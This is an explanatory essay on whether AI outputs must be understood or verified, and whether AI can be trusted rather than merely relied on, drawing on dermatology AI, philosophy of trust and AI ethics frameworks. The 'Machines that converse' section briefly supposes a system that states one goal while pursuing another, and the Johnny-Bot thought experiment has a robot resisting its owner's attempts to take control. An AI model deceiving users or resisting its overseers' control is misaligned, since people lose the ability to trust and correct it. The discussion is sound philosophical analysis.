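# The need for trust in AI: why people ask for verification and certainty of its outputs

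## The argument that AI must be understood or shown to be reliable

People increasingly act on the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they cannot judge for themselves. Banks use such systems to assess loan applicants, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and hospitals to find disease in images. According to a common argument in AI ethics, people should act on an output only if they either understand how the system works or have evidence that its results are reliable. Writers usually present this as an argument about trust. Whether it holds depends largely on whether those are the only two options.

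### The mole and the network

A doctor runs a photograph of a patient's mole through a neural network, which labels the mole cancerous. The patient asks why, but neither the doctor nor the engineers who built the network can explain. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use a similar case. They write that physicians can interpret such an output, and in many cases even verify it, but cannot explain how the algorithm arrived at it.

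The network is a model, meaning a mathematical function that turns an input (the picture) into an output (a score for each disease). Training sets its millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody writes in a rule for telling a melanoma from a harmless mole. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, started with a network that could already sort everyday photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, removed its last layer and retrained it on images of skin. They had 129,450 clinical images, each labelled with a disease, about a hundred times more than earlier researchers had used. Each picture went in as a grid of 299 by 299 pixels, or about 268,000 numbers, counting three colour values per pixel. The network computed its scores, the training program compared them with the label, and backpropagation worked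 out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error slightly. After enough rounds, the scores mostly agree with the labels, including on pictures not used in training.

The system outputs a probability for each of 757 classes of disease. It adds up the probabilities of the malignant classes, and if the total, say 0.7, reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen, the word "malignant" appears on the screen. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also alarms more healthy people. A person could answer part of the patient's question by explaining why the threshold was set where it is, but could not explain why her mole scored 0.7.

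Durán and Jongsma borrow a distinction from Jenna Burrell, who separated the opacity that comes from corporate or state secrecy, from a lack of technical training, and from the scale and character of machine learning itself. An expert with full access to the mole network still faces the last kind. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that a neural network is completely transparent in a strictly mathematical sense, since anyone with the file can inspect every weight. In a simple linear model, each coefficient corresponds to something in the world, so one can read off how much an extra millimetre of diameter raises the score, but a single weight in the mole network corresponds to nothing that a dermatologist has a name for. Esteva and colleagues examined their network by reducing the 2,048 numbers that its last hidden layer produced for each picture to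 a point on a two-dimensional map, where melanomas gathered in one area and ordinary moles in another. The map is evidence that the network had separated the two, but it doesn't show which features of a particular mole the network used to do so.

A system is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow its steps from input to output. Most of the literature starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which says that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) concludes from this that a system can be opaque only to somebody, not in itself. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek replace Humphreys's phrase with "steps of the justification". This makes it clearer why opacity matters for belief, since people cannot go through the steps that would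 show an opaque system's output to be right. Interpretability is the extent to which people can follow how a model gets from input to output. Transparency is the knowledge they have when they can follow it, and it comes in degrees.

Verification means checking a claim and confirming that it is true. The claim may be about how the system works ("the network responds to the border of the mole") or about one output ("this mole is a melanoma"). These claims need very different checks, since the first requires access to the network and the second requires a biopsy of the mole.

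### The argument in steps

1. People act on AI outputs whose truth they cannot see for themselves.
2. Acting on an output requires good reason to think the output right.
3. Good reason comes either from knowing how the system produced the output or from evidence that the system is reliable.
4. So people who act on AI outputs need one or the other.

Authors often state the conclusion in terms of trust, but the argument requires only the concept of reliance. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or responsibility.

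The first premise is an observation, and the mole case is no longer hypothetical. DERM, a system from the company Skin Analytics, assesses pictures that healthcare staff take with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DERM went live in October 2026 across 18 hospital organisations of England's National Health Service (NHS) and can discharge people with harmless lesions without a dermatologist. These patients go home because of an output that they could not have judged. How far the premise applies to doctors depends on their expertise. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) describes a study in which a recent model did better than less experienced clinicians and worse than experts. An expert has grounds for disagreeing with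 an output that a junior colleague may lack.

Durán and Jongsma state the second premise for medicine: a physician has no moral justification for giving a treatment without reliable knowledge that it is likely to benefit the patient. They claim only that this knowledge is necessary, not that it is sufficient. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. For safety's sake, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups may be fully entitled to believe the output, but believing it is not enough to decide what to do.

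"Right" also needs care when the output is a probability. A doctor who removes a mole with a one-in-ten chance of being cancer needs reason to think that figure is about correct, not that the mole is cancer. She can also give the figure some weight without fully accepting it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues for treating an AI output as one reason to weigh with all the others rather than as a verdict that replaces them, because it is risky to defer entirely to systems that are opaque and seem infallible. On that view, the second premise requires reason to give the output a certain weight.

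The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which joins two positions that philosophers usually present as rivals. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defines both. Under the first, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown the steps by which the algorithm reached it and the person has reason to think those are the real steps. Under the second, the person is justified if the output comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that usually gives true outputs and that people have designed, coded and maintained with recognised marks of reliability. Durán holds the second view, which he calls computational reliabilism.

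His example is BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that researchers used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Someone who wants transparency would justify the choice by tracing it through the system's graph of genes, drugs and diseases: baricitinib inhibits a protein that helps the virus enter cells, it binds to another that affects how infectious some viruses are, and certain rival drugs do only part of this. A reliabilist would look outside the program, at the methods and expertise that went into it and at how its results fared when other scientists examined them. The numbered argument is neutral between the two views, which may be part of its appeal. Some authors want both transparency and reliability. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) asks that systems used in professional reasoning indicate where they stop being reliable, and that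 users be able to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output.

### Two routes that the argument leaves out

The doctor can also remove the mole and send it to a pathologist. If the pathologist finds melanoma, the network's output was right, even if the network had a terrible record or had responded to a smudge on the lens. The biopsy would be just as good as evidence if a coin toss had prompted it. Checking an output is therefore a separate way to justify trusting it, not just a way to gather more evidence about the source.

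Duede argues that a good deal of AI-assisted science works this way. He uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, where people look for ideas, and the context of justification, where they defend findings. In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric properties of knots and an algebraic property, the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so a link seemed likely. By measuring which inputs most affected the predictions, they narrowed the search to three quantities. They then formed a conjecture and proved it by ordinary mathematics, and the proof does not depend on the network. The network's opacity did not weaken the result because nobody offered its output as the finding. Duede grants that opacity is a problem when the output is the finding,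 as he says happens in medical diagnosis.

Even in medicine, where a network's outputs can sometimes be checked, the checking is uneven. Doctors biopsy moles that look suspicious but normally leave those that score low. The low scores most need checking in this case, but nobody has a reason to check them, so if the network has missed a melanoma, the first sign of the mistake may be that the mole has grown.

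The argument's second omission is that people can rely on others who have checked, which is the only option most people have. The patient will never look at the biopsy slide, so she takes the pathologist's word for it. Hospitals use DERM because the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, has looked at the evidence. NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* announces a three-year recommendation, during which hospitals are to gather more evidence. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says a site may let the system work autonomously only once there is local confidence in how staff use it. It also says that patients with black or brown skin should have a second read, since fewer of the cases so far come from these groups. Patients can benefit from these checks without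 knowing about them. Someone who uses a phone app to check her own skin may have no such body assessing it for her, and in December 2026 ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* reported a study that found such apps may be unreliable.

Durán could reply that his view already accounts for this, because he counts expert competence and the practices of a research community among the marks of a reliable algorithm. That seems fair for the experts who assess the algorithm, but it does not describe the patient, who has none of their evidence and knows at most that somebody has it. Still, not everyone can rely on others, since someone must at some point have opened the system, measured its record or checked its outputs.

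The repaired third premise lists four ways to justify believing an output: knowing how the system produced it, having evidence that the system is reliable, checking the output itself, and relying on others who have done one of these. The conclusion then becomes the weaker claim that people who act on AI outputs need at least one of the four, and an opaque system rules out only the first.

### What the demand is for

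The most obvious worry is error. A network can score well in tests for a bad reason. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* calls such a network by its usual name, a "Clever Hans" predictor, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. This has happened in dermatology. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* cites a study in which markings on the skin raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, causing false alarms. Knowing how the network reached its scores would expose the fault, but so would testing it on moles with and without markings. A biopsy would also reveal the mistake, though only for one patient at a time. If the aim is to avoid harm, any method that catches the mistakes is enough.

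Whether people are owed reasons is a separate question from whether the network is reliable. Even if it were never wrong, a patient might feel that she should not lose a piece of her shoulder, or in other settings a loan or her liberty, because of a number that nobody can explain. *A dialectical lens for AI and medical humanities* applies this complaint to consent, arguing that consent becomes a formality when patients cannot understand the logic behind a proposed treatment and physicians cannot explain it. The numbered argument does not support this complaint, because it concerns only whether the output is right. Durán and Jongsma think the complaint is misdirected. In their view, a system threatens a patient's autonomy when it offers one treatment and no choice, and a physician can discuss options, risks and side effects without explaining the algorithm. That answers a patient who wants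 to know what to do next, but not one who wants to know why she was singled out, which may be all that someone refused a loan wants to know.

Responsibility is another concern. If the network misses a melanoma, somebody should answer for it, but *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* describes the division of professional and legal responsibility in such cases as unresolved. One argument is that doctors cannot answer for what they do not understand. Durán and Jongsma object that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, though few could explain how the scanners work. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. The scanner comparison does seem to show that a doctor can be responsible for choosing and using an opaque tool. It is less helpful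 when the system discharges a patient without involving a dermatologist. In that case, the responsible person has to be someone who approved the arrangement.

The argument from adoption differs from the others because it concerns what makes people willing to use a system, and a reassuring but false explanation could make them just as willing as a true one. *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, a review, finds some agreement in the literature that black boxes lower clinicians' and patients' trust and acceptance, and concludes that explainability is key, "because people trust what they can understand". That claim may be wrong, since according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, explanations can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. Durán and Jongsma cite a few qualitative studies in which patients gave other grounds for accepting medical AI, including a reliable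 system and a trained physician who stays involved.

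## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A patient may accept medical AI because the system is reliable and a trained physician stays involved. She is then relying on both the machine and the physician, but many philosophers think she can trust only the physician. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform as it should. These philosophers think trust requires something more, but they disagree about what. The answer largely determines whether it makes sense to speak of trusting an AI system at all.

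### What turns reliance into trust

Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* illustrates the difference between reliance and trust with two examples. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine and come home at seven every Monday for a month, and he plans to rob it next Monday. He relies on her to keep to her routine, and he has decent evidence that she will, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to. Brendan has a painful chronic illness. When it gets worse, he goes to Dr Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she can do something about the pain. He both relies on her and trusts her.

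Each man has a track record to go on, so the difference must lie elsewhere. Annette Baier argued that it lies in goodwill. In her view, to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill towards you, rather than on their habits, fear or anger. Jane bears Stan no goodwill, since she doesn't know that he exists. Karen Jones added that when you trust someone, you expect them to be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. Russell Hardin looked at the trusted person's motives, particularly whether they take your interests into account because they are yours. Katherine Hawley left feelings out of her account, in which trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it.

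These accounts differ on some ordinary cases. Suppose an employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears the law. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) takes this example from the philosopher Nancy Potter and argues that the women can rely on the man but not trust him. Baier and Hardin would agree, since he acts neither from goodwill nor for their sake. Suppose instead that a surgeon has never broken her word to anyone but finds a patient tiresome, and he knows she does. On Baier's account it is hard to say that he trusts her, but on Hawley's he can trust her completely. The difference matters for AI because a machine without feelings has no goodwill, but it is less clear whether it could have a commitment or carry someone else's.

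Ryan divides these accounts of trust into affective and normative ones. Affective accounts require goodwill, while normative accounts require that the trusted party ought to do what they are trusted to do and can be blamed for failing. He contrasts both with a rational account, on which trusting someone is just calculating that they will probably do what one hopes. On all three, the person who trusts is confident, believes the other party is competent, and stands to lose something if the trust is misplaced.

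### A friend, a car and a chatbot

Philosophers commonly test for trust by asking which reaction would be fitting if things went wrong. Someone whose friend repeats her secret has reason to feel betrayed and to expect an apology. If her car does not start, she may be disappointed, but as Durán and Pozzi point out, it would be out of place to demand an apology from the car. Ryan gives the similar examples of a broken lift and a dog that tears up the couch.

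A chatbot is a harder case, because it can produce an apology. If it wrongly tells someone that two medicines are safe to take together, she may well feel betrayed, which raises the question of whether that feeling is appropriate. The nearest case in this literature is a thought experiment by Herman Tavani, which Ryan discusses. Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a humanlike robot driver, Johnny-Bot. He orders it to go through a red light because his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses, since its job is to protect the passengers, and resists his attempts to take control. Tavani feels let down, but grants that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because Johnny-Bot's programming meant it could not freely have done otherwise. Ryan agrees, and concludes that Tavani had misplaced his trust.

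The test describes how people treat friends and cars, but it cannot settle the case of the chatbot on its own. Ryan thinks that only disappointment fits because only full moral agents can betray anyone, and someone who doubts that will not accept his reading of the test either. Animals also complicate the test. Ryan's dog owner merely relied on his dog, but *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) reports that other writers cite a guide dog, a prosthesis and an institution as non-human things that people trust. A blind person whose guide dog leads her into traffic would probably not feel betrayed as she would by a friend. If she still trusted the dog, then trust does not always involve the possibility of betrayal.

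### A psychiatrist who did not deserve trust

Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification, and a court found her guilty of fraud. Durán and Pozzi use her case to separate trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, and Alemi's patients very likely had it. Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make the trusted party deserve that attitude, and she lacked them. If her patients had learned that she had never been to medical school, they would have stopped trusting her, although nothing about her would have changed.

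People also fail to trust those who deserve it, for instance because of prejudice about sex, race or class. And someone can trust the right party for a bad reason. A man who chooses an excellent doctor because her office is near the station is lucky, since choosing that way could also have led him to Alemi.

Raising people's trust in an AI system is a separate task from making the system trustworthy. An advertisement can raise trust without reducing the system's error rate. Better training data can reduce the error rate, but this will not raise trust if nobody notices the improvement.

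### The argument that AI is not a fit object of trust

Ryan and Hatherley both conclude that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Put together, their reasoning runs as follows.

1. Trusting someone to do something involves more than predicting that they will do it.
2. It also involves expecting either that they will act from goodwill or that they will do what they ought to do and answer for it if they don't.
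3. AI systems have no goodwill.
4. AI systems cannot answer for what they do.
5. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Stan and Jane support the first premise. Ryan also points to peace treaties and amnesties, in which people trust others who have bad records. He cites Onora O'Neill's observation that competent judges with the same evidence should roughly agree on how reliable someone is, but nobody expects them all to trust the same people. If trust were only a prediction, they should also agree on whom to trust.

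Ryan's case for the third premise depends on feeling. A program may detect that someone is upset and select a comforting reply, but if it feels nothing, then nothing matters to it, including whether someone is counting on it. Hardin had already written that he would not, in the usual sense, trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one that served his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily. Hatherley, who quotes him, thinks that AI systems have no motives, so trusting one would be like trusting the sun to rise. That comparison seems to go too far, because the skin-cancer network, unlike the sun, was built for a purpose, and its makers may be at fault if it fails to find melanomas.

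The fourth premise concerns blame. Hatherley observes that if a system misses a disease and the patient dies, people will blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, because blaming the system would be misguided. Some writers doubt that anyone can be blamed. Matthias argued that the makers of learning machines cannot fully control how the machines act, so holding the makers responsible would offend our sense of justice. Ryan replies that if a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to deny responsibility by citing the car's autonomy. If responsibility makes companies more cautious about what they release, he thinks that caution is warranted.

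People can have a trusting attitude towards a chatbot, just as Alemi's patients had one towards her. Ryan claims that such trust is always misplaced, because an AI system is not the kind of thing that could deserve it. He places AI systems, like the lift, among the things that people rely on but neither trust nor distrust, so he is not calling them untrustworthy in the way that liars are. Thomas Metzinger, whom Freiman quotes, made the same complaint when he called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense.

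*Intentional machines* separates this conceptual claim from the moral claim that people should not trust AI because doing so is dangerous. Joanna Bryson makes the moral case by arguing that companies will escape liability if they can blame a system's autonomy for what goes wrong. DeCamp and Tilburt worry that if people come to speak of trusting machines for their accuracy, they may lose sight of the human motives that trust in a doctor involves. These arguments could succeed even if the conceptual one failed, because they concern what happens when people talk of trusting machines.

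Hatherley also argues that if AI systems come to diagnose better than doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will end up relying on something they cannot trust instead of someone they can. The NHS patients whom DERM discharges without a dermatologist are already in roughly this position. They may get a more accurate answer but lose the chance to rely on someone they can trust.

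Most replies attack the second premise, which lists only two candidates for the extra factor. In *Medical AI*, Mainz (2023) argues against Hatherley that at least one philosophical account of trust fits medical AI.

### Accounts of trust that a machine could satisfy

*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) distinguishes trust from mere reliance by whether the user relies without control, where control means gathering and processing further information about whether the trusted party is reliable. A physician with a new system for recommending treatments begins by comparing its advice with her own judgement. After enough good experience, she uses it without checking, which the paper calls simple trust. Reflective trust is the belief that the system is trustworthy, and someone who holds that belief and has also stopped checking has paradigmatic trust. *Caveat usor* (2023)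 notes the similarity to C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude.

On this view, trust in AI is possible and probably common. It can also easily be misplaced, because simple trust doesn't require believing that the system deserves it, and a busy physician could slide into it. Ferrario and colleagues add that developers often retrain such systems on new data, so the same patient might get a different answer at a different time. A physician who has stopped checking may then be relying on a version of the system she has never examined. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that a program that learns cannot be as trustworthy as one that does not, unless someone sufficiently controls how it learns.

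Durán and Pozzi doubt that simple trust is anything more than reliance. People can rely on something, such as a reading lamp, without constantly updating their beliefs about it, and it is unclear why no longer checking it should turn reliance into something else. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) treats reliance as the basic relation and derives trust from it as a matter of degree. On this view, the less effort a person puts into checking a system while using it, the more she trusts it. This may be useful for describing behaviour, but it does not explain why betrayal hurts.

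Philip Nickel tries to keep the moral side of trust without attributing moral duties to the machine. On his account, to trust is to grant discretion, which means letting another party settle a question while expecting that it will, and should, settle it well. In Durán and Pozzi's example, a physician lets a system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She expects it to work as it should because that is its purpose. The duty to make it work falls on the designers and developers, so she trusts them through the system. Durán and Pozzi object that it is then unclear whether she trusts the system or only the people who made it. Still, Nickel's account can explain how a system can fall short of what its makers owe its users, which Hatherley's sunrise example leaves out.

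Other accounts specify what an AI system must do to be trustworthy. Alon Jacovi and fellow computer scientists describe trust in AI as contractual. A user trusts a system to do some stated thing, such as giving equally accurate results for men and women, and the system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can keep it. This resembles Hawley's account, except that people make the commitment and the machine only has to meet it. The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp base trustworthiness on obligations that come from a system's function. An AI system is trustworthy if it meets them, and it needs no feelings for this, just as a heart needs none to have the function of pumping blood. Under a contract, users at least know what they may expect, but a system's function may have little to do with their interests. A video service's recommender, for example, may do exactly what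 its makers designed it to do, which is to keep people watching, and viewers would have little reason to call it trustworthy.

Starke and colleagues, in *Intentional machines*, keep the requirement of agency but make it much easier to meet. According to Durán and Pozzi, Starke and colleagues use the model of the Berlin key, which its owner cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. If the key counts as an agent in the weak sense that it helps to get the door locked, so can an AI system. People can then ask about a system's "intentions" as well as its reliability and competence, and discriminatory results would give them less reason to trust those intentions. But nobody could reasonably blame a key for anything, and agency this weak does not seem enough to answer Ryan's fourth premise.

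*Trust in Medical AI*, which deals with diabetes apps, keeps the word "trust" for AI but distinguishes two notions of it, one for relations among humans and one for relations between humans and AI. Both start from reliance, have an ethical side and matter where someone is vulnerable. Between people, the ethical side concerns motives and obligations, while for an AI system it concerns such things as whether the system treats people fairly and leaves them in control.

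One argument for keeping the word "trustworthy" is that "reliable" covers too little. Durán and Pozzi mention a network that sorted ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals with high reported accuracy. However accurate it was, no judge should send people to prison because of their facial features. People who object to that want more than accuracy from a system, and "trustworthy" is a convenient word for the other qualities they want. Ryan prefers the term "reliable AI". One could also say "accurate and fair", which is more specific and does not suggest that the machine has good intentions.

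### The people behind the system

Some philosophers agree with Ryan about machines but think that talk of trusting them makes sense as shorthand for trusting the people behind them. In an example that Freiman takes from Gloria Origgi, people who cross a bridge and trust it not to collapse are trusting those who built it and those who maintain it. Margit Sutrop similarly says that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Ryan accepts this. He says that a customer of the auction site eBay relies on its algorithms but trusts the company to protect her from fraud. If an algorithm harms her because nobody took proper precautions, its developers or users have broken her trust.

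This fits the betrayal test well. If a user learns that a chatbot's maker sold her conversations after promising not to, she can feel betrayed by the company, and the company can owe her an apology. It also fits Bryson's view of responsibility. She argues that institutions are complex and autonomous too, yet people hold them to account, often by keeping records of who did what and why.

The view is less helpful when nobody has done anything wrong. As Durán and Pozzi note, developers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do. A company might keep every promise it made about the skin-cancer network, and the network might still miss a melanoma. The patient would suffer a serious failure, but nobody would have betrayed her. That may be the right conclusion, since a careful doctor can also miss a melanoma without betraying the patient.

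In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al argues that using an AI system does not show that people trust it. People watch what Netflix recommends without knowing how it chooses, but in his view this does not mean they have begun to trust the system, because trust has a specific function that is absent between people and AI.

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) consider the communities that will live with a system as well as the people who make it. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through relationships with others. They see trust as a moral relationship that people build over time and that AI only mediates, and they deny that a system becomes trustworthy by meeting legal, ethical and technical standards. They propose four principles for developers: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity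 and "design publicity". All four centre on long-term collaboration with communities, and cases from health care and education illustrate them. They also want developers to document whom they consulted and how those people's values shaped the design.

This account helps explain why a good test result may not win people over. Amugongo and colleagues argue that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may be rational to distrust an AI system even when it complies with every principle, because they have reason to expect bad treatment from those who use it. The account is hard to apply at scale, because a clinic can work with one community for years but the maker of an app with users in a hundred countries cannot do that with all of them. It also doesn't easily explain Alemi's case. Some of her patients may have had a long relationship with her, but their trust was mistaken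 because of a fact about her, and it is hard to describe that mistake without treating trustworthiness as a property.

### Machines that converse

Ryan wrote about narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. A chatbot that can discuss almost anything and offers help in the first person differs from the systems he had in mind. Whether this difference affects his argument depends on what one thinks conversation adds.

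Sutrop, as Freiman reports her view, allows that people could trust a humanlike AI. She describes trusting as a two-way process in which the trusted party expresses competence, goodwill and commitment. A chatbot can produce such expressions. Mark Coeckelbergh goes further and argues that appearances may be enough for what he calls virtual trust or quasi-trust, because some artefacts appear to people as something like other persons. Ryan replies that people can say they trust such an artefact, but that this trust is misplaced and may deceive them about what the machine can do and hide who is responsible for it.

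Durán and Pozzi survey two other positions that grant machines a little more agency or intention. Chen holds that one can attribute a "derived" intentionality to AI systems from behaviour such as language processing and chess, since the systems are products of human intentions. He requires only that they be disposed to prove reliable when others trust them. Lewis and Marsh think reserving agency and intention for humans is unjustified. In their view, whether a system can betray people depends on its purpose and on whether it can deceive them, so people need to know its goals before they trust it.

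Deception is perhaps the best reason to think that conversation matters. A lamp can fail, but it cannot tell its owner that it is working. If a system described one goal while pursuing another, the deception would be more like a friend's betrayal than a car's breakdown. But it would not show that the system cared about anyone or could take the blame, and Ryan denies both in his premises. Conversation may simply make it easier for people to place trust where he thinks it does not belong.

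### What verification leaves to trust

People often ask for AI that they can both verify and trust, but verification may remove the need for trust. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) argues that people need to trust only when the outcome is uncertain and puts them at risk. Trust is often a fallback for situations that are too complex to understand, or that would take more effort to understand than it is worth. Transparency reduces uncertainty, and with it the need for trust. Someone who had all the information about an AI system and understood all its inner workings would not need to trust it. Yet many of the roughly 100 ethics documents that Reinhardt examined treat transparency as a way to build trust.

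Verification does not replace trust, partly because people usually check a system at one time and rely on it at another. An engineer inspects a bridge in spring, and people drive over it in November. The inspection gives them grounds for trust, but they don't know what has happened to the bridge since. The physician in Ferrario and colleagues' example also checks first and trusts later. Verification would replace trust only if it continued for as long as people relied on the system and covered everything that could go wrong.

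Reinhardt grants in a footnote that, even for someone who knew all about a system, developing and using it would still involve other relationships of trust. If a dermatologist could follow every step the skin-cancer network takes from photograph to score, she would still be counting on people to have labelled the training images correctly, on the hospital to run the version it tested, and on the manufacturer to report failures elsewhere. Her patient, who has verified nothing, would be counting on the dermatologist as well. Each of them could in principle check some of this, but only by relying on someone else's records or tools. Verification moves trust from the system to its makers, its data and the people who check it, and these include parties that can have goodwill, make commitments and take the blame.

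Between people, checking can also damage trust. A husband who reads his wife's messages every evening and finds nothing suspicious knows more about her but hardly trusts her more, and she would have reason to be hurt if she found out. Nobody has to avoid testing a neural network for fear of hurting it in this way.

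## Trust as a goal in policy and industry documents

Governments, companies and professional bodies have written hundreds of documents about ethical AI, and many of these make trust a goal. Few distinguish trust from reliance the way philosophers do. Such a document matters to a loan applicant, or a patient with a suspicious mole, if it requires an organisation that follows it to give people better grounds for relying on its system.

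### How often trust comes up, and in what sense

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles or guidelines that organisations had issued by April 2019, including 19 from companies and 18 from government agencies. One researcher labelled the relevant passages, and two then sorted the labels into eleven principles. Trust came up in 28 documents and transparency in 73, and no principle came up in all 84. The search covered only five languages and found nothing from any individual African or South American country. The counts include every document that mentions a principle, however briefly.

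"Trust" has several meanings in the 28 documents. Some call for trustworthy technology, others for trustworthy developers, and several, including Microsoft's and Sony's, stress customers' trust. IBM wrote in 2017 that AI could not "fulfill its world changing potential" unless people trusted its recommendations and judgments.

The proposals for building trust are just as varied. The leaders of the G7 countries suggested dialogue among everyone with a stake in AI, and the network Women Leading in AI proposed a "Certificate of Fairness". Other writers recommend education, reliability, accountability, or monitoring a system's integrity over time. Jobin and colleagues cite twelve documents whose writers want transparency because they think it fosters trust, but the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, would rather ensure that AI meets public expectations than demand that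 people can understand it. This is close to the reliabilist view that Durán defends. Among the 28 documents, Jobin and colleagues found one explicit warning against too much trust, in a 2014 report on robotics by the French research-ethics commission CERNA.

In her later review of about 100 documents, Reinhardt found a few more warnings, some of them about "blind" trust. A few writers also suggest that there is a correct level of trust, but most want to build, foster, increase or maintain trust. They connect trustworthiness most often with transparency, and only sometimes with traceability or verifiability. They rarely mention certification or who developed a system. IBM says it wants transparency because "we don't blindly trust those who can't explain their reasoning". That is true of some relationships, but patients trust pathologists even though few could follow a pathologist's reasoning.

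*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão et al., 2024) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries. It grouped reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness into one category, which appeared in 78% of the documents. This category is much wider than the one in the earlier count, so the higher figure does not mean that interest in trust has more than doubled. Under the review's definition, people should be able to attest "verifiably" that a system is safe and robust, which would promote trust and acceptance. Companies mentioned reliability most often (in 87.5% of their documents), while governments mentioned transparency most often (89.5%). One possible reason is that a company can demonstrate reliability without showing anyone how its product works.

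Writers who agree on transparency may still want different things. Corrêa and colleagues compare two definitions of it. One includes audits and a right to know, while the other would let people "look under the hood" but mentions neither. About 98% of the documents offer non-binding guidance, and even among those from governments, fewer than a fifth propose binding rules.

### What the main frameworks require

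The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has the definition that comes closest to a test. Its 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", so a good reputation alone is not enough. But the definition doesn't require that anyone has actually verified the system, and it allows for low expectations. A chatbot that invents one reference in ten would meet the expectations of users who expect that error rate. Stakeholders can also want different things. For example, a bank may want few defaults, while a loan applicant wants a fair hearing.

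Researchers who write about trustworthy AI do not often verify it. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the ISO vocabulary to examine papers from AIES and FAccT, two of the main conferences on AI ethics. They began with 235 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that contributed to understanding it. Transparency appeared in 21 of these and reliability in three. In 34 of the 43, the researchers did not explicitly verify or validate anything, meaning that they gave no evidence from tests or real use that a system had the relevant properties. Philosophical papers might reasonably omit such evidence, but about two-thirds of the 43 were empirical, so roughly 20 empirical papers must have lacked it. Of the nine papers that gave some evidence, five relied on surveys, which can show that people find a system trustworthy but not that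 it is. Mehrotra and colleagues also describe a tension between papers that base trustworthiness on seeing how a system works and papers that base it on demonstrated reliability. The argument's third premise contains the same division.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew on the ISO vocabulary for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats one, "valid and reliable", as the basis for the others. It says organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it, and record any limits on how well this holds outside the conditions in which the system was developed. NIST also wants systems to be transparent, explainable and interpretable, so that people can find out what happened, how the system reached its decision and what the decision means for them. It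 notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists the group's seven requirements for AI systems: human control, robustness and safety, data protection, transparency, fairness, benefit to society, and accountability. Under robustness, the group asks for reliable and reproducible results and, where errors are unavoidable, an indication of how likely they are. Under transparency, it asks for explanations but concedes that a black box's outputs cannot always be explained. In those cases, developers should make decisions traceable, allow audits and tell people what the system can and cannot do. The group therefore accepts substitutes for understanding, much as in the repaired version of the argument.

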